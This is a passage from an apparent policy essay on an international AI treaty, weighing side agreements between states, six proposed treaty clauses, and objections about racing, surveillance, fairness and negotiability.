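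**The giver breaks the side agreement.** Suppose the leading state stops delivering chips but keeps to the training limit. Freeing the dependent state from the limit would let a quarrel between two governments endanger everyone else, but holding it to the limit would mean it was giving up training for nothing. A common fund could compensate the dependent state for, say, a year while the two sides tried to settle the dispute. If they failed, the dependent state could withdraw with normal notice. The fund should recover the money from the leading state so that others don't end up paying its debts.

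### Six clauses

Negotiators could also write general rules for side agreements into the treaty.

| Clause | Problem it solves | Problem it creates | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of side agreements | Members can't see what others have promised | It may expose military secrets | Inference from the UN's rule on registering treaties |
| Ban on weaker obligations | Two members excuse each other from the rules | Members will argue over what counts as weaker | Partly the Vienna Convention, with inferred additions |
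| Equal terms for all members | Early joiners get worse terms than later ones | Each concession becomes more expensive | Inference from trade rules |
| Deduction from common funds | Members pay twice for the same cost | States will relabel payments | Inference, with a partial model in the Montreal Protocol |
| Assurances that outlast a government | A successor drops the promise | Governments will promise less | Inference from the work of Patell and Guest |
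| Joint consent to exemptions | A private exemption harms other members | One member can block a harmless request | Partly Scher and colleagues, and the nuclear suppliers' rule |

A public register containing the full text of side agreements would deter states that want to promise intelligence or military help. Negotiators could instead publish the parties, date and subject of each agreement, and show the text only to a small panel. The panel would have to be separate from the MIRI draft's technical body, which must give the United States and China everything it receives, including, for example, a secret Japanese promise to South Korea. A government might still hide its most damaging promises from the panel.

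The treaty could forbid any side agreement that weakens a member's obligations by letting it train more, hide more or escape penalties. The ban on escaping penalties would go further than the Vienna Convention. Inspection methods could differ if each met the common detection standard. A member could still keep an unwritten promise to protect another member by voting against every penalty, and nobody could prove why it had done so.

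**Equal terms.** Requiring states to offer every member the same benefits could deter useful offers. Suppose selling cheaper chips to one hesitant state would cost the leading state 2, and the leading state values the hesitant state's membership at 20. Offering the same price to 30 members would cost 60, so the leading state wouldn't make the offer. Equal terms are therefore best for benefits that everyone needs, such as permission to buy monitored chips and a fair hearing for training requests. They would be a poor rule for military protection, because states face different threats, and dangerous for exemptions.

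**Deduction.** Crediting the donor for part of its payments, as the Montreal Protocol does, would give it a reason to report them and still save the other members money.

**Change of government.** A promise could require two years' notice before it ends, so an American president who took office in January 2029 couldn't lawfully end it before January 2031. This protects the recipient from a sudden reversal, but not from a president willing to break the law, so the promise would still need a penalty for breaking it, such as a forfeited deposit. Voters could also reasonably object that their new government had to keep a promise they had elected it to end.

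**Joint consent.** If all 30 members had to approve an exemption, and each independently had a 5% chance of blocking a harmless one, at least one would block it 79% of the time. Requiring approval from two-thirds of the members, plus any state that could show it faced special harm, would be more workable. Belfield describes chips that could enforce such decisions by starting a frontier training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. Engineers would first have to build this feature into new chips, and older chips would not be covered.

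If negotiators could get only two of these clauses, the register and the ban on weaker obligations would probably be the most useful. The deduction and equal-terms clauses both depend on knowing what states have promised, which the register would show. The ban would also cover exemptions that nobody consented to, because these are weaker obligations.

### The case against such treaties

Many objections apply even to a well-drafted treaty. Americans who expect their country to win the race ask why it should give up its lead to a rival that may cheat. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead but think racing is the greater risk. They also give both countries the right to verify compliance themselves. Finke uses an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind, so the United States may be giving up less than its leaders claim.

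This reply works only for a government that takes the danger seriously. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. In the earlier example, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would join without a side payment only if the chance of catastrophe was at least 37.5%. A government that considered extinction far worse than losing the race would join at a lower risk. One that doubted the danger would want a large side payment or would refuse to join.

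Another objection is that a fixed limit would allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued through Finke's five-year first phase, a legal run of 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes about 2.4 × 10^26. They propose to address this with the research ban and the power to lower the limit. If the ban failed, the treaty might only delay dangerous models, though the delay could still be valuable if safety researchers used it well.

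Critics also worry about surveillance, since the treaty would track chips and monitor both training and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the current path is worse, because a superintelligence under human control might leave power with as few as one to ten people. That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, the monitoring would do harm long before it prevented anything.

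Poorer countries have reason to resent a treaty that lets a few states decide who may have advanced chips. Belfield acknowledges that many people make the same complaint about the NPT, but argues that a treaty would at least give states a way to earn access, which simple export controls do not. Whether poorer countries accept this argument may depend on the side agreements. A poor state would have good grounds for complaint if it kept every rule and a richer neighbour got better terms in return for hosting a military base.

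Finally, the treaty may be impossible to negotiate. Scholefield and colleagues describe researchers who think rivalry between states is too strong, and their policies too different, for a treaty or a new institution in the near future. These researchers prefer to strengthen existing bodies and agree on voluntary standards and declarations, which might lead to stronger agreements later. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will doesn't exist today. They want a text ready in case leaders change their minds, and suggest starting with easier steps such as sharing information about data centres.

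The history of arms control gives both sides some support. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up agreements during the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. By the late 1980s, American inspectors were living beside a Soviet missile factory. Governments did accept inspections they had once refused, but this took more than fifteen years, and AI developers may need less time than that to build what the treaty is meant to prevent.
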